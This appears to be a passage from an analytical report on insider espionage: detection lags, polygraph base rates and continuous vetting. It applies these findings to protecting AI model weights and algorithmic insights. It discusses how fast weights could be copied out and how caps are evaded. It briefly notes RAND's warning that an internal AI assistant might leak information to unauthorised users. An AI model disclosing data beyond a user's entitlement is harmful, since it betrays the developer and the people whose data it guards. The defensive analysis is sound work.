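Seventeen well-known cases are a poor sample, because long and damaging careers attract the official inquiries and the books. The Defense Personnel and Security Research Center (PERSEREC), which the Defense Department set up in 1986 after the arrest of the Navy spy John Walker, keeps a much larger record. Herbig (2017), in *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015*, used it to study 209 US citizens who had spied or tried to. She worked from open sources and counted some leakers, unregistered foreign agents and trade-secret thieves along with conventional spies. She grouped people by when they began:

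| How long the spying lasted | Began 1947–1979 | Began 1980–1989 | Began 1990–2015 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caught before passing anything | 6 | 29 | 19 | 54 |
| Less than 1 year | 14 | 10 | 14 | 38 |
| 1 to 4.9 years | 23 | 16 | 22 | 61 |
| 5 years or more | 25 | 19 | 12 | 56 |
| Total | 68 | 74 | 67 | 209 |

About a quarter of the spies never delivered anything, and slightly more than a quarter lasted five years or longer. Among the 155 who delivered something, 36 percent lasted that long. A career as long as Ames's is therefore fairly common among spies who get past the first attempt.

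These figures measure how long people spied, which can be much shorter than the time it took to find them. Someone who sold secrets for two years and was arrested 25 years after stopping would count as a short case. Herbig also lists when each person began spying and when they were arrested. Of the 209 people, 18 were arrested at least 20 years after they began. Larry Wu-Tai Chin of the CIA had the longest gap. He began spying for China in 1952 and was arrested in 1985.

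Some of the starting dates are uncertain. Herbig dates the start of Montes's spying to 1980, which puts her among the 18, but the Defense Department's inspector general found that she first met a Cuban intelligence officer in December 1984. Herbig also dates Manning's leak from November 2009, two months before the first upload. Counting from that date, detection would have taken six months instead of four.

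The contrast between leakers and spies holds in this sample, though the numbers are small. Herbig lists seven people whose information went to the American public, usually through journalists. They were arrested between four months and just over four years after they began. The evidence that company cases were detected quickly looks weaker. Herbig dates the start of Boeing engineer Dongfan Chung's spying to 1979, but the FBI did not search his home until 2006 or arrest him until 2008.

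How a spy first makes contact seems to strongly affect how long the spying lasts. Herbig and Wiskoff (2002), in *Espionage Against the United States by American Citizens 1947-2001*, studied an earlier version of the database, which covered 150 people. Of the 94 volunteers, 36 were caught before they passed anything and only 13 lasted five years. Of the 32 recruited by a foreign intelligence service, one was caught at the start and 13 lasted five years. Volunteers have to approach somebody, and the FBI watches embassies and has agents pose as buyers. Many of the 1980s volunteers were young servicemen who were caught in these ways.

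Montes fits the pattern, since a fellow student introduced her to the Cubans. Ames and Hanssen both volunteered, but each avoided the usual danger. Ames had permission to meet Soviet officials, and Hanssen mailed his 1985 offer to a Soviet official's home.

PERSEREC's data on what exposed people is poor. Herbig counted 258 mentions of a detection method, sometimes several for one person. Surveillance accounts for 32 percent of them and tips for 28 percent. Surveillance often begins after someone is already a suspect, so the 32 percent is weak evidence of what first raised suspicion. Another 17 percent fall into a mixed category that includes video and internet monitoring, financial analysis, suspicious polygraph results and documents captured in Iraq. That is consistent with monitoring having played a small part, but Herbig warns that much of the data is missing and that authorities sometimes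 disguise how they caught a spy.

Tips depend on colleagues being willing to give them. In a 1994 PERSEREC poll, which Herbig describes, the public split evenly between immediately reporting a co-worker who broke security rules and first advising them to stop. In later focus groups, people said they would report behaviour with an obvious connection to security, such as keeping classified papers at home, more readily than drinking or marital trouble. But people may not do what they say in a focus group. Teixeira's superiors advised him to stop rather than reporting him immediately, although the notes he pocketed had a very obvious connection to security.

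Some spies also give colleagues little to report. Herbig found reports of unexplained affluence for 44 of the 209, or 21 percent. The true share could be higher because open sources often omit such details, but a search for sudden wealth would still miss people who spied without pay, as Montes did.

### The insiders who are missing

All these figures cover only people who were caught, which makes detection look faster than it is. Suppose that every July two people start spying on an agency, a careless one who is caught after two years and a careful one who is caught after 20. The true average lag is 11 years.

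Suppose the agency looks back after the first ten years, when twenty people have started spying. It has caught eight of the careless ones, each after two years, so its records show an average lag of two years. The other two careless spies began too recently to have been caught, and all ten careful ones are still spying. The agency would probably think it was doing well. In its third decade it would begin to catch the careful spies, and the average would rise even if its security had not changed.

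The share of spies who lasted five years or more fell from 37 percent of those who began before 1980 to 26 percent in the 1980s and 18 percent after that. Part of this decline, which Herbig calls heartening, may arise because the record stops in 2015. Someone who began in 2012 could enter it only by being caught within three years. Better detection may also have helped, but these figures aren't enough to tell how much each factor contributed.

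Later editions of the database corrected the early figures as longer-running cases came to light. In 2002, Herbig and Wiskoff knew of 20 people who had begun in the 1990s, only one of whom (5 percent) had lasted five years. In *Changes in Espionage by Americans* (Herbig, 2008), the share was 19 percent of the 37 people known to have begun since 1990. The 2017 list includes five people who began in the 1990s and were arrested between 2003 and 2005, more than five years after they started and too late to appear in the 2002 figures. The share also rose partly because the later editions included people charged as unregistered foreign agents.

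The short detection times at AI companies warrant the same caution. OpenAI was founded in 2015, so no insider there could yet have gone undetected for 21 years, as Hanssen did.

Counts of spies omit people who are never caught or whose cases never become public, however long researchers wait. Herbig and Wiskoff note that some spies' files remain classified and that the government has let others go to avoid revealing secrets in court. Herbig wrote in 2008 that a chart of active spies by year "may reveal more about espionage prosecutions than about espionage itself".

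Other missing cases would probably shorten the average lag and raise the share of insiders caught by employers' monitoring above what the table shows. A company that catches an engineer on the first afternoon he copies files can dismiss him quietly and avoid a trial. Nobody outside the companies knows how many such cases there are.

Schulte could easily have gone undetected. The CIA's own task force acknowledged that the agency might still not have noticed the theft if he had been working for a foreign state. The CIA discovered it after eleven months only because WikiLeaks decided to publish.

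## What clearances and polygraphs caught and missed

Ames, Hanssen, Montes, Manning, Snowden, Schulte and Teixeira all held security clearances when they took secrets. A background check judges a person's past, but motives and circumstances can change later. Ames ran into debt after more than twenty years at the CIA, and Schulte quarrelled with a colleague. Because nearly everyone an agency vets is loyal, even a fairly accurate test will flag far more loyal people than spies.

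### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) illustrated polygraph screening with a hypothetical workforce of 10,000 people, ten of them spies. The council, part of the US National Academies, was reviewing the evidence on polygraphs for the Energy Department, which runs the nuclear weapons laboratories. It assumed an accuracy index of 0.90, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. At that accuracy, if an examiner tested one spy and one loyal employee picked at random, the spy would look more deceptive nine times out of ten. The council thought a real screening test would do worse.

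The agency still has to decide how suspicious a result must look to count as a failure. The first four rows are the council's figures, and the last two follow from them:

| | Sensitive threshold | Strict threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Spies who fail | 8 | 2 |
| Loyal employees who fail | 1,598 | 39 |
| Spies who pass | 2 | 8 |
| Loyal employees who pass | 8,392 | 9,951 |
| Chance that someone who fails is a spy | About 1 in 200 | About 1 in 20 |
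| Chance that someone who passes is a spy | About 1 in 4,200 | About 1 in 1,245 |

In a workforce of 10,000 that includes ten spies, the sensitive threshold fails 16 percent of loyal employees, or 1,598 people, along with only eight spies. The strict threshold gives the right answer for more than 99.5 percent of the workforce but passes eight of the ten spies. Ames and Montes both passed polygraph tests, and passing at the strict threshold lowers the chance that a person is a spy only from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,245.

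A rate of one spy per 1,000 employees is probably far too high. It would mean about 4,200 spies among the 4.2 million people with US clearances, whereas Herbig found 209 known cases in nearly seventy years. At one spy per 10,000, a polygraph set to the sensitive threshold would fail about 2,000 loyal employees for every spy it caught.

The odds are much better once an agency knows it has a mole and has narrowed the search. The team that caught Ames listed 198 employees with access to the lost cases. If one of them was a spy and everyone took the sensitive test, about 32 loyal people would fail, few enough to investigate properly. Examiners could also ask about particular events, which suits the polygraph better than general questions about a whole career. All 57 studies that the National Research Council used to measure accuracy tested people about specific incidents, typically mock crimes.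 The polygraph's accuracy in those studies was "well above chance, though well below perfection". Only one field study dealt directly with screening job applicants, and it was flawed.

Routine screening flagged Harold Nicholson, a CIA officer who spied for Russia. He took polygraph tests in October 1995, and a computer review gave a 0.97 probability of deception on two questions about foreign intelligence services, according to an FBI affidavit quoted in *What's more effective than the polygraph?*. The FBI investigated him and arrested him in November 1996. The National Research Council recommended using a failed test only as a reason to investigate further, not as grounds for punishment.

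### Deterrence and admissions

Agencies that use the polygraph say that catching liars from their charts is only part of its purpose. The test may discourage people with something to hide from applying, and those who take it often admit things that no record contains. In May 1993 the NSA told the White House that voluntary admissions in the polygraph process supplied over 95 percent of its information on people who fell short of the clearance guidelines. The Energy Department's stated reasons for introducing screening in 1999 included deterrence, early warning of leaks and faster interim clearances, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*.

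The National Research Council accepted that polygraph screening probably has some value in deterring people and drawing out confessions, but attributed this to people's belief in the test rather than to its accuracy. By that reasoning, a convincing fake could have the same effects. Strong public belief in the polygraph therefore helps an agency, but the same belief among its security staff can lead them to relax other checks.

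The NSA's figure is also weak evidence about spies, because it counts an applicant who admits to taking drugs the same as one who admits to espionage. A trained spy is presumably among the least likely to confess.

The American Polygraph Association, which represents examiners, also defends the test's accuracy. It cites 80 research projects since 1980 that found accuracy between 80 and 98 percent, though it concedes that most of them concerned specific events. Even if a test judged 98 percent of both spies and loyal employees correctly, it would wrongly fail about 200 people in the council's example, instead of 1,598. The agency would still have to clear about 20 innocent people for each spy the test caught.

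In 2006, the Energy Department stopped polygraph screening of people without a specific cause, which cut the number subject to testing from more than 20,000 to between 2,000 and 2,500. It kept some random tests, which may preserve part of the deterrent. Intelligence agencies largely continued as before. A former official who oversaw vetting wrote in Defense One (2025) that polygraphs remain central to clearances there, although reviews in 2004 and 2019 reached similar conclusions to the council's. The Federation of American Scientists noted that a later directive from the director of national intelligence allows agencies to start new polygraph programmes.

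A 1988 law bars most private employers in the United States from requiring polygraph tests, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Polygraph Policy*, so companies such as Google and Twitter could not have screened their engineers this way.

### The cost of false suspicion

Failed tests are hard to follow up mainly because a background investigation may not distinguish the eight spies from the other 1,598 people who fail the sensitive test. Doctors can follow an imperfect screening test with a more accurate one, but the National Research Council pointed out that no such second test exists for the polygraph. Money is a smaller obstacle. At the $5,410 that DCSA charged in 2023 for its fuller clearance investigation, examining all 1,606 people would cost about $8.7 million, or $1.1 million per spy, and Ames alone did far more damage than that.

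An inquiry can end with no proof either way, leaving a loyal employee under suspicion. Some skilled people leave because of a false result, and others because they fear one. In 1999, a group of senior scientists and engineers at Sandia National Laboratories, a weapons laboratory, warned that polygraph testing would probably make the country less secure.

The National Research Council found that being suspected can also make truthful people react to questions much as liars do. While investigators pursue the wrong person, as the FBI did with Brian Kelley, the real spy can keep spying.

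### What vetting could have seen

Nine of the main cases involved Americans with government clearances. The last column gives a judgement on whether automated checks of outside records, such as bank and court records, could have found the warning sign.

| Insider | Turned before or after hiring | Main warning sign on record | Visible to automated checks? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rocha | Probably before | None known | No |
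| Montes | Before | False claim to a degree | No, her agency already knew |
| Ames | After | House without a mortgage, large cash transactions | Probably |
| Hanssen | After | Relative's report of hidden cash, unexplained bank deposits | Perhaps the deposits |
| Martin | After | None known | No |
| Snowden | After | Entry in the shared clearance database | Yes |
| Manning | After | Violent outburst at work | No |
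| Schulte | After | Misuse of administrator rights | No |
| Teixeira | After | Memoranda about his handling of intelligence | No |

Seven of the nine had not yet done anything wrong when they were hired, so even a perfect background check that day could have exposed at most two, Montes and Rocha. To catch them, investigators would have had to discover a relationship that both sides were hiding.

For seven of the nine, somebody recorded a warning sign but nobody acted on it effectively. This group overlaps with the other two, since Montes was already a Cuban agent when DIA learned of her false degree. Automated checks might have helped with three of the seven (Ames, Hanssen and Snowden). For the other four, the person's own agency already had the information.

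In September 2026, the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general reported that dozens of immigration employees had stayed in sensitive positions despite security concerns (Newhouse, 2026, *Dozens of federal immigration employees stayed in sensitive positions despite security concerns*). The department replied that it was "simply incorrect" to suggest that they had held national security positions for years without appropriate vetting.

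### Continuous vetting in 2026

Continuous vetting is meant to catch changes after hiring. It is part of Trusted Workforce 2.0, an overhaul of federal vetting that began in 2018. Computers repeatedly check the names of cleared staff against criminal, terrorism and financial databases and public records. A match raises an alert, and an official decides whether it needs investigation. Agencies also add their own information, and some events can prompt a fuller inquiry. Under the old system, an arrest soon after a reinvestigation could go unnoticed for years unless somebody reported it.

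DCSA has enrolled roughly four million clearance holders in continuous vetting, according to Defense One's *Federal background-check overhaul is finally on track, DSCA says* (2025). It stopped offering periodic reinvestigations at the end of June 2026, with a few exceptions. The government also wants to enrol staff who do not handle secrets. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) put enrolment across the whole vetted workforce at 78 percent for April to June, with the rest due by September 2028. The council, which runs the overhaul, rated its own management of risk "Poor", the second-lowest of five grades, because improvements to continuous vetting were late. It had given itself the same rating the quarter before, although it said then that the changes had substantially improved the government's ability to find and resolve problems.

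The delays come largely from the computer system meant to support the whole process. The Defense Department expected to finish it in 2019 and now aims for late 2027, according to *Personnel Vetting* (Czyz, 2026), a Government Accountability Office (GAO) testimony to Congress. The department had spent $2.4 billion on it and the older systems by 2024, and expects to spend another $2.2 billion. Meanwhile, agencies use the older systems for continuous vetting, and a third of the agencies GAO surveyed said the delays had disrupted that vetting.

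The number of alerts for officials to review has more than tripled, from about 30,000 a quarter in fiscal 2023 to more than 100,000 between April and June 2025, according to Czyz. The later figure is about one alert that quarter for every 40 people enrolled, and nearly all of these alerts must concern people who are not spies. But unlike a failed polygraph test, an alert usually points to something an investigator can confirm, such as an arrest or an unpaid debt.

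People still have to confirm the alerts. The number awaiting a fuller investigation rose from 9,000 to 27,000 in the spring of 2026, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026). That September, a contractor's security director complained that unresolved alerts were keeping staff out of new posts, ExecutiveGov reported. A backlog delays innocent people and could also hide a spy like Aldrich Ames.

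### People refused or deterred

The strongest argument for clearances is that they keep out some people who would have become spies, either by rejecting them or by deterring them from applying. These people never appear in a list of spies. Suppose an agency refuses 500 applicants a year, one of whom would have become a spy. Over twenty years it would prevent twenty espionage cases, which could easily justify the whole system, but it would also turn away 9,980 people who would have been loyal, and it would never learn which applicants were the twenty.

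Vetting can also be useful without predicting anything. A former CIA and NSA executive argues in Homeland Security Newswire's *Security Clearances Don’t Determine Whom a President Can Trust* that vetting reveals risks leaders may not know about. Leaders can then accept a risk knowingly instead of choosing not to find out about it.

The small number of known spies doesn't show how much spying vetting prevents, because the number would also be small if hardly anyone wanted to spy. A better test would compare people whom adjudicators barely approved with people they approved without hesitation. If the barely approved group later committed many more serious breaches, refusing applicants who fell just short of approval would probably prevent some too. Espionage is so rare that researchers would have to count lesser offences, such as taking classified papers home.

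To measure deterrence, an agency could introduce polygraph tests at some sites before others, then compare how many breaches are confirmed and how many applicants withdraw at each site. It could also ask convicted spies during debriefings whether they had avoided jobs that required a test. To support the claim about admissions, agencies would need to count confessions of espionage separately from confessions of drug use, and record how many they confirmed.

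Little evidence of what clearances and polygraphs caught or missed is public, and the government's basic figures on clearances are poor. GAO's *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025) checked 305 statistics that the Office of the Director of National Intelligence used to oversee the clearance process and found 63 percent inaccurate or incomplete. Among the statistics on continuous vetting, 86 percent were inaccurate or incomplete. The office's staff told GAO that they used the data to judge progress only on how long clearances take.

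## Administrator access and the protection of AI model weights

Vetting did not identify most of the insiders in these cases, so the damage depended largely on what their jobs and accounts let them do. Snowden, Schulte, Teixeira and Alzabarah helped run or maintain systems that other people used. Manning, Montes and Ding had the ordinary access of an analyst or an engineer. AI developers employ both kinds of people, and a control that stops a researcher may not stop the administrator who operates it.

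### What administrator rights added

The last column gives a judgement on which controls would have mattered most. The row with an asterisk is based on prosecutors' accusations.

| Insider | Position | What the access made possible | Most relevant controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snowden | Systems administrator | Searching colleagues' drives, removing files in bulk | A second person for copying to drives |
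| Schulte | Developer with administrator rights | Restoring his own access, copying backups, deleting logs | Closing open sessions, logs kept out of his reach |
| Teixeira | Network technician | Reading intelligence unrelated to his job | Enforced need to know, checks on printing |
| Alzabarah* | Site reliability engineer | Viewing the private details of many users | Narrower access, review of look-ups |
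| Manning | Intelligence analyst | Bulk copying from databases she was allowed to search | Limits on volume, software and writable discs |
| Montes | Intelligence analyst | Memorising what she read | Shorter access lists |
| Ding | Software engineer | Uploading design files he was entitled to see | Blocks and alerts on outgoing transfers |

Only Snowden and Schulte clearly relied on access rights that ordinary users lack. Teixeira was a technician, but he took notes from reports and printed them, which anyone with his clearance and a network account could have done. Alzabarah could see more user data than a manager like Abouammo, but Twitter still logged what he viewed.

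Administrators are harder to restrict because they run the security controls, and their job may include moving large amounts of data, as Snowden's did. An employer can limit them only by giving part of their power to someone else, for example through a two-person rule like the one the NSA began to apply after Snowden's leaks.

A two-person rule works only if the second person checks what they are approving. People do small favours for colleagues they trust. One of Ding's colleagues scanned his badge for him, and a hurried engineer might likewise approve a colleague's request without checking it.

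Controls on ordinary users are more familiar and usually cheaper. They could have done a lot to stop Manning, who copied about 250,000 cables with a program she was not allowed to install, but they would have done almost nothing to stop Montes, who looked up only what her job justified and memorized it.

### Running a model without being able to copy it

An analyst who is allowed to read a cable can always write down what it said, but few people who work with an AI model need to see its weights. A researcher can send the model a question and receive an answer while the weights stay on a server. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research organisation RAND, recommended that staff reach the weights only through software designed to make copying difficult. If such an interface works, a researcher with Manning's kind of access can't take the file, though the people who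 maintain the servers and the interface might still be able to.

RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff from leading AI companies but only two specialists in insider threats. They listed 38 attack vectors, meaning ways of getting closer to the weights, which ranged from unpatched software to bribery and the military seizure of a building. The experts estimated how feasible each would be for five classes of attacker. RAND then set out five security levels, each intended to stop one more class:

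| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Attackers' approximate resources | Measures that bear on insiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Access limits, an access log |
| 2 | Professional opportunists | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Weights kept on servers, copies monitored |
| 3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million, or one insider | Fewer people with access, hardened interfaces, approval by several people, an insider-threat programme |
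| 4 | Standard operations by leading state services | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million | Hardware limits on the output rate, protected logs, tests of employees' integrity |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion | Isolated network, supervised access for everyone |

The second level does not cover insiders, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks to a system at that level. At the third level, a developer assumes that an attacker may already have legitimate access. It keeps two independent layers of security so that one failure does not expose the weights, and it hires outside testers to act as malicious employees. In 2024, RAND thought that the fifth level was not yet possible and that developers would probably need help from the national security agencies to reach it.

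RAND put insiders in the same class as criminal syndicates because defending against either requires a similar investment. The third level is therefore a reasonable target for stopping a disgruntled engineer who acts alone. It is not designed to stop an engineer who, like Montes, works for a foreign intelligence service, because operations by such services belong to the two highest levels. The most damaging spies in the agency cases would have been outside the third level's scope.

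The experts disagreed strongly about how many people should be able to reach the weights. Some said a model could not be secure unless the number fell to the low tens. Others thought such a cut unnecessary, impractical or not worthwhile. The investigators who caught Ames could have worked through a list of 30 people much faster than the 198 they had. A smaller group is also less likely to include a spy. But it has to do all the maintenance, at all hours, and may start sharing passwords as Schulte's branch did. RAND argued that better interfaces would ease this conflict by letting more people use a model without being able to copy it.

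### How long the weights take to copy

A large file can also be hard to steal because it takes time to move. A model with a trillion weights, or parameters, at one byte each fills one terabyte. At one megabyte a second, copying it takes a million seconds, or about 12 days. At one gigabyte a second it takes a thousand seconds, or about 17 minutes. The table gives times for other files, including the CIA's highest estimate of what Schulte took:

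| File | 1 megabyte a second | 100 megabytes a second | 1 gigabyte a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| A trillion weights at two bytes (2 terabytes) | 23 days | 5.6 hours | 33 minutes |
| A trillion weights at one byte (1 terabyte) | 12 days | 2.8 hours | 17 minutes |
| A trillion weights at half a byte (500 gigabytes) | 6 days | 1.4 hours | 8 minutes |
| 100 billion weights at one byte (100 gigabytes) | 28 hours | 17 minutes | Under 2 minutes |
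| CIA files, upper estimate (34 terabytes) | 13 months | 4 days | 9 hours |

Because model weights are large files, a developer can slow their theft by capping how fast data may leave the machines that hold them. The cap need not interfere much with customers, because text takes up little data. A service that sends out a million words a second, at six bytes a word, uses six megabytes a second. A thief who secretly used all of that capacity would still need about two days to copy out a one-terabyte model.

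RAND reported a heated debate over such caps. Some experts thought them extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others called them ineffective and very disruptive. One difficulty is that developers also move weights between their own data centres, which requires exceptions to the cap. The person who handles these is usually an administrator, as Snowden was. RAND's fourth level calls for hardware to enforce the cap, which would make it harder for an administrator to lift it by changing a setting.

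Twelve days is also short compared with the detection lags in these cases. A developer would have to limit the outgoing flow to about 35 kilobytes a second to make a one-terabyte copy take eleven months, as long as Snowden went undetected, and that is too slow for almost any commercial service. A more realistic cap helps mainly by making the copying a long and unusual transfer that security staff could notice, but they would have to do so within days.

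The CIA task force thought that the Gold folder of finished hacking tools was protected partly by its size, which was several terabytes. But it also estimated that the same thief might have taken as much as 34 terabytes of other material. If the thief took anywhere near that much, several more terabytes would not have been much of an obstacle.

A network cap does not prevent copying to physical media. Someone who can attach a fast portable drive to the right machine could copy a one-terabyte model in 17 minutes and carry it out of the building. Thieves can also shrink the file by storing each weight less precisely, usually with some loss of quality, or take a smaller model that is still useful. RAND's list of attack vectors includes distillation, in which an attacker trains a new model to imitate the original's answers. This does not require the weights, because the attacker can collect the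 answers through the same channel that customers use.

### Techniques that fit in a conversation

AI developers also have secrets much smaller than the weights, called algorithmic insights. These are techniques or know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper, such as a more efficient way to train them. According to *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND report by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues published in July 2026, such improvements halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. A thief can run a stolen model immediately but needs chips, data and engineers to benefit from a stolen insight. The thief can, however, use the same insight in one model after another.

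Some insights can be explained in a few sentences, so a rival might learn one from an overheard phone call, a conversation at a party or a screen in a café. The person who gives it away may not realise it. A spy who memorises information, as Montes did, could take an insight home without copying anything. The recorder at OpenAI could also have captured one. RAND's 2024 measures included routine sweeps for unauthorised devices, but their purpose was to protect weights. A company that swept only its data centres would not have found the recorder behind the television.

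The July report draws on a workshop and follow-up work with 20 experts, who considered human sources the most serious threat to insights. It lists 44 attack vectors, most carried over from the 2024 list. The additions include looking over someone's shoulder and drawing information out of current or former employees. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also warn that an internal AI assistant with wide access to code may reveal information to a user who has no right to see it. Alfozan allegedly asked Codex about a Saudi ministry, but prosecutors have not said that it gave him anything he was not entitled to.

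RAND mainly recommends dividing insights into compartments. At its second level, teams avoid telling colleagues things they don't need to know. At the third, the company draws up access lists, has staff sign a separate confidentiality agreement for each compartment and uses software to enforce the boundaries. At the fourth, the computer's operating system keeps even a privileged user in one compartment from reading files in another. This would have limited someone with Schulte's privileges, and it is a much stronger guarantee than a written rule. The fourth level also requires a second person for access to the most sensitive insights.

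These measures become harsh at the highest levels. The fourth level limits foreign travel, includes reviews of employees' social media posts and requires staff to report relationships. The fifth bans remote work on the protected insights and may require staff to live on site. Experts with intelligence backgrounds mostly considered the expensive physical measures essential against foreign states, while some cybersecurity specialists doubted that they were worth the money. Neither group had much evidence about how often foreign spies have taken insights from AI companies, and too few cases are known to settle the disagreement.

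### What developers claim to stop

Companies say less about their controls than RAND does, partly because details would help an attacker. After the recorder became public, OpenAI said its security programme was "designed to protect against a wide range of threat actors, from insider risks" to nation states, according to the Los Angeles Times. The statement leaves out how many employees can reach the weights, whether one administrator can copy them alone and how fast data can leave the servers.

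In May 2025, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced early limits on outgoing bandwidth around its model weights and said that two people had to authorise access to them. When it revised its safety policy that month, it also listed some attackers it did not claim these protections would stop, including sophisticated insiders such as employees who already had access to systems that process the weights. Snowden and Schulte had that kind of access in their own organisations. Anthropic revises the policy often, so these commitments may have changed since 2025.

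A company that admits such an exclusion helps customers and officials see which risk remains. But the excluded people are also the ones who could do the most damage. Bandwidth limits and two-person approval should make theft harder for them too, even if the company does not promise to prevent it.

### Clearances for AI company staff

RAND proposes security clearances, or an equivalent check, for AI company staff only at the fifth level and only for particular insights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe such vetting as a more direct defence than compartments against an employee whom a foreign service has placed in the company, though still imperfect.

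There are good arguments for going somewhat further. A clearance investigation can examine records that an employer cannot easily check, and cleared people must report foreign contacts. The government can also share classified warnings with them. Twitter learned about Alzabarah from an outside warning, reportedly from the FBI. If nobody at a company has a clearance, officials may have to leave out details the company needs to know where to look. Vetting a small group would not be very expensive. At the 2023 price of the government's fuller investigation, vetting 50 administrators would cost about $270,000.

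The strongest argument against relying on security clearances is that most of the cleared insiders in the main cases had done nothing wrong when they were hired. A top-secret clearance also takes months, while some insights give a company an advantage for only a few weeks, so a secret might lose its value before a new researcher is cleared.

Citizenship is probably the largest obstacle. The US government normally grants clearances only to its own citizens, and American AI companies employ many foreign researchers. A citizens-only rule would have kept out Ding, and also Alfozan, whom no court has convicted. It would have missed Jin and Abouammo, who were American citizens. It would also exclude many loyal scientists, some of whom would then work for foreign competitors.

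Requiring clearances therefore seems easier to justify for the few administrators who can copy the weights than for all research staff. Clearances would add a check on the people whom technical controls restrain least, but they should not be a reason to let any administrator work alone.

The government has shown more interest in protecting AI models, though not specifically in clearances for the people who build them. The Justice Department's statement on the Alfozan case, as National Herald reported it, cited a presidential memorandum on superintelligence but did not name it. The most likely candidate is a memorandum that President Trump signed in June 2026, described in Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026). That memorandum told agencies to work more closely with AI companies and to guard the most advanced models, and the data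 centres that run them, from foreign adversaries.

The word "superintelligence" does not rule out the June memorandum. Eastern Eye's *Trump’s AI power move* reports that in late September Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" where the law allows. The Justice Department made its statement in October, so it may simply have been following that order.

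### Differences from intelligence agencies

Keeping secrets is part of an intelligence agency's purpose, and its employees expect restrictions. Many AI researchers built their careers at universities by publishing, and they still exchange ideas at conferences and work from home. Strict limits on who can see what would slow them down and might persuade some to leave. But this difference is easy to exaggerate, because developers who need to work quickly seem to dislike the same controls wherever they work. The CIA task force blamed the Vault 7 theft on a culture that "too often prioritized creativity and collaboration at the expense of security".

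AI secrets also lose value faster than many government secrets. Leaking a foreign agent's name puts the agent in danger for as long as the government they betrayed can reach them. If the computing power needed for a given performance keeps halving every eight months, it falls to an eighth after two years, and a stolen model saves the thief correspondingly less. A company may therefore reasonably spend less on protecting an old model than a new one. But an old model remains as capable as it was, so if it could help someone build a weapon, it could still do so after a rival had released something better.

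Obama's 2011 order on insider threats applies to classified networks. It does not cover a private company's network merely because that network holds a powerful model. RAND describes its security levels as guidance for security teams, not as a mandatory standard.

A company's commercial model weights are not normally classified, so prosecutors would probably charge an employee who took them with theft of trade secrets, as they did with Ding. He received a day less than a year for stealing AI designs, while Teixeira received 15 years for leaking classified documents. The two cases differ in many ways, but an engineer who copies a model risks less punishment than an airman who leaks classified documents.
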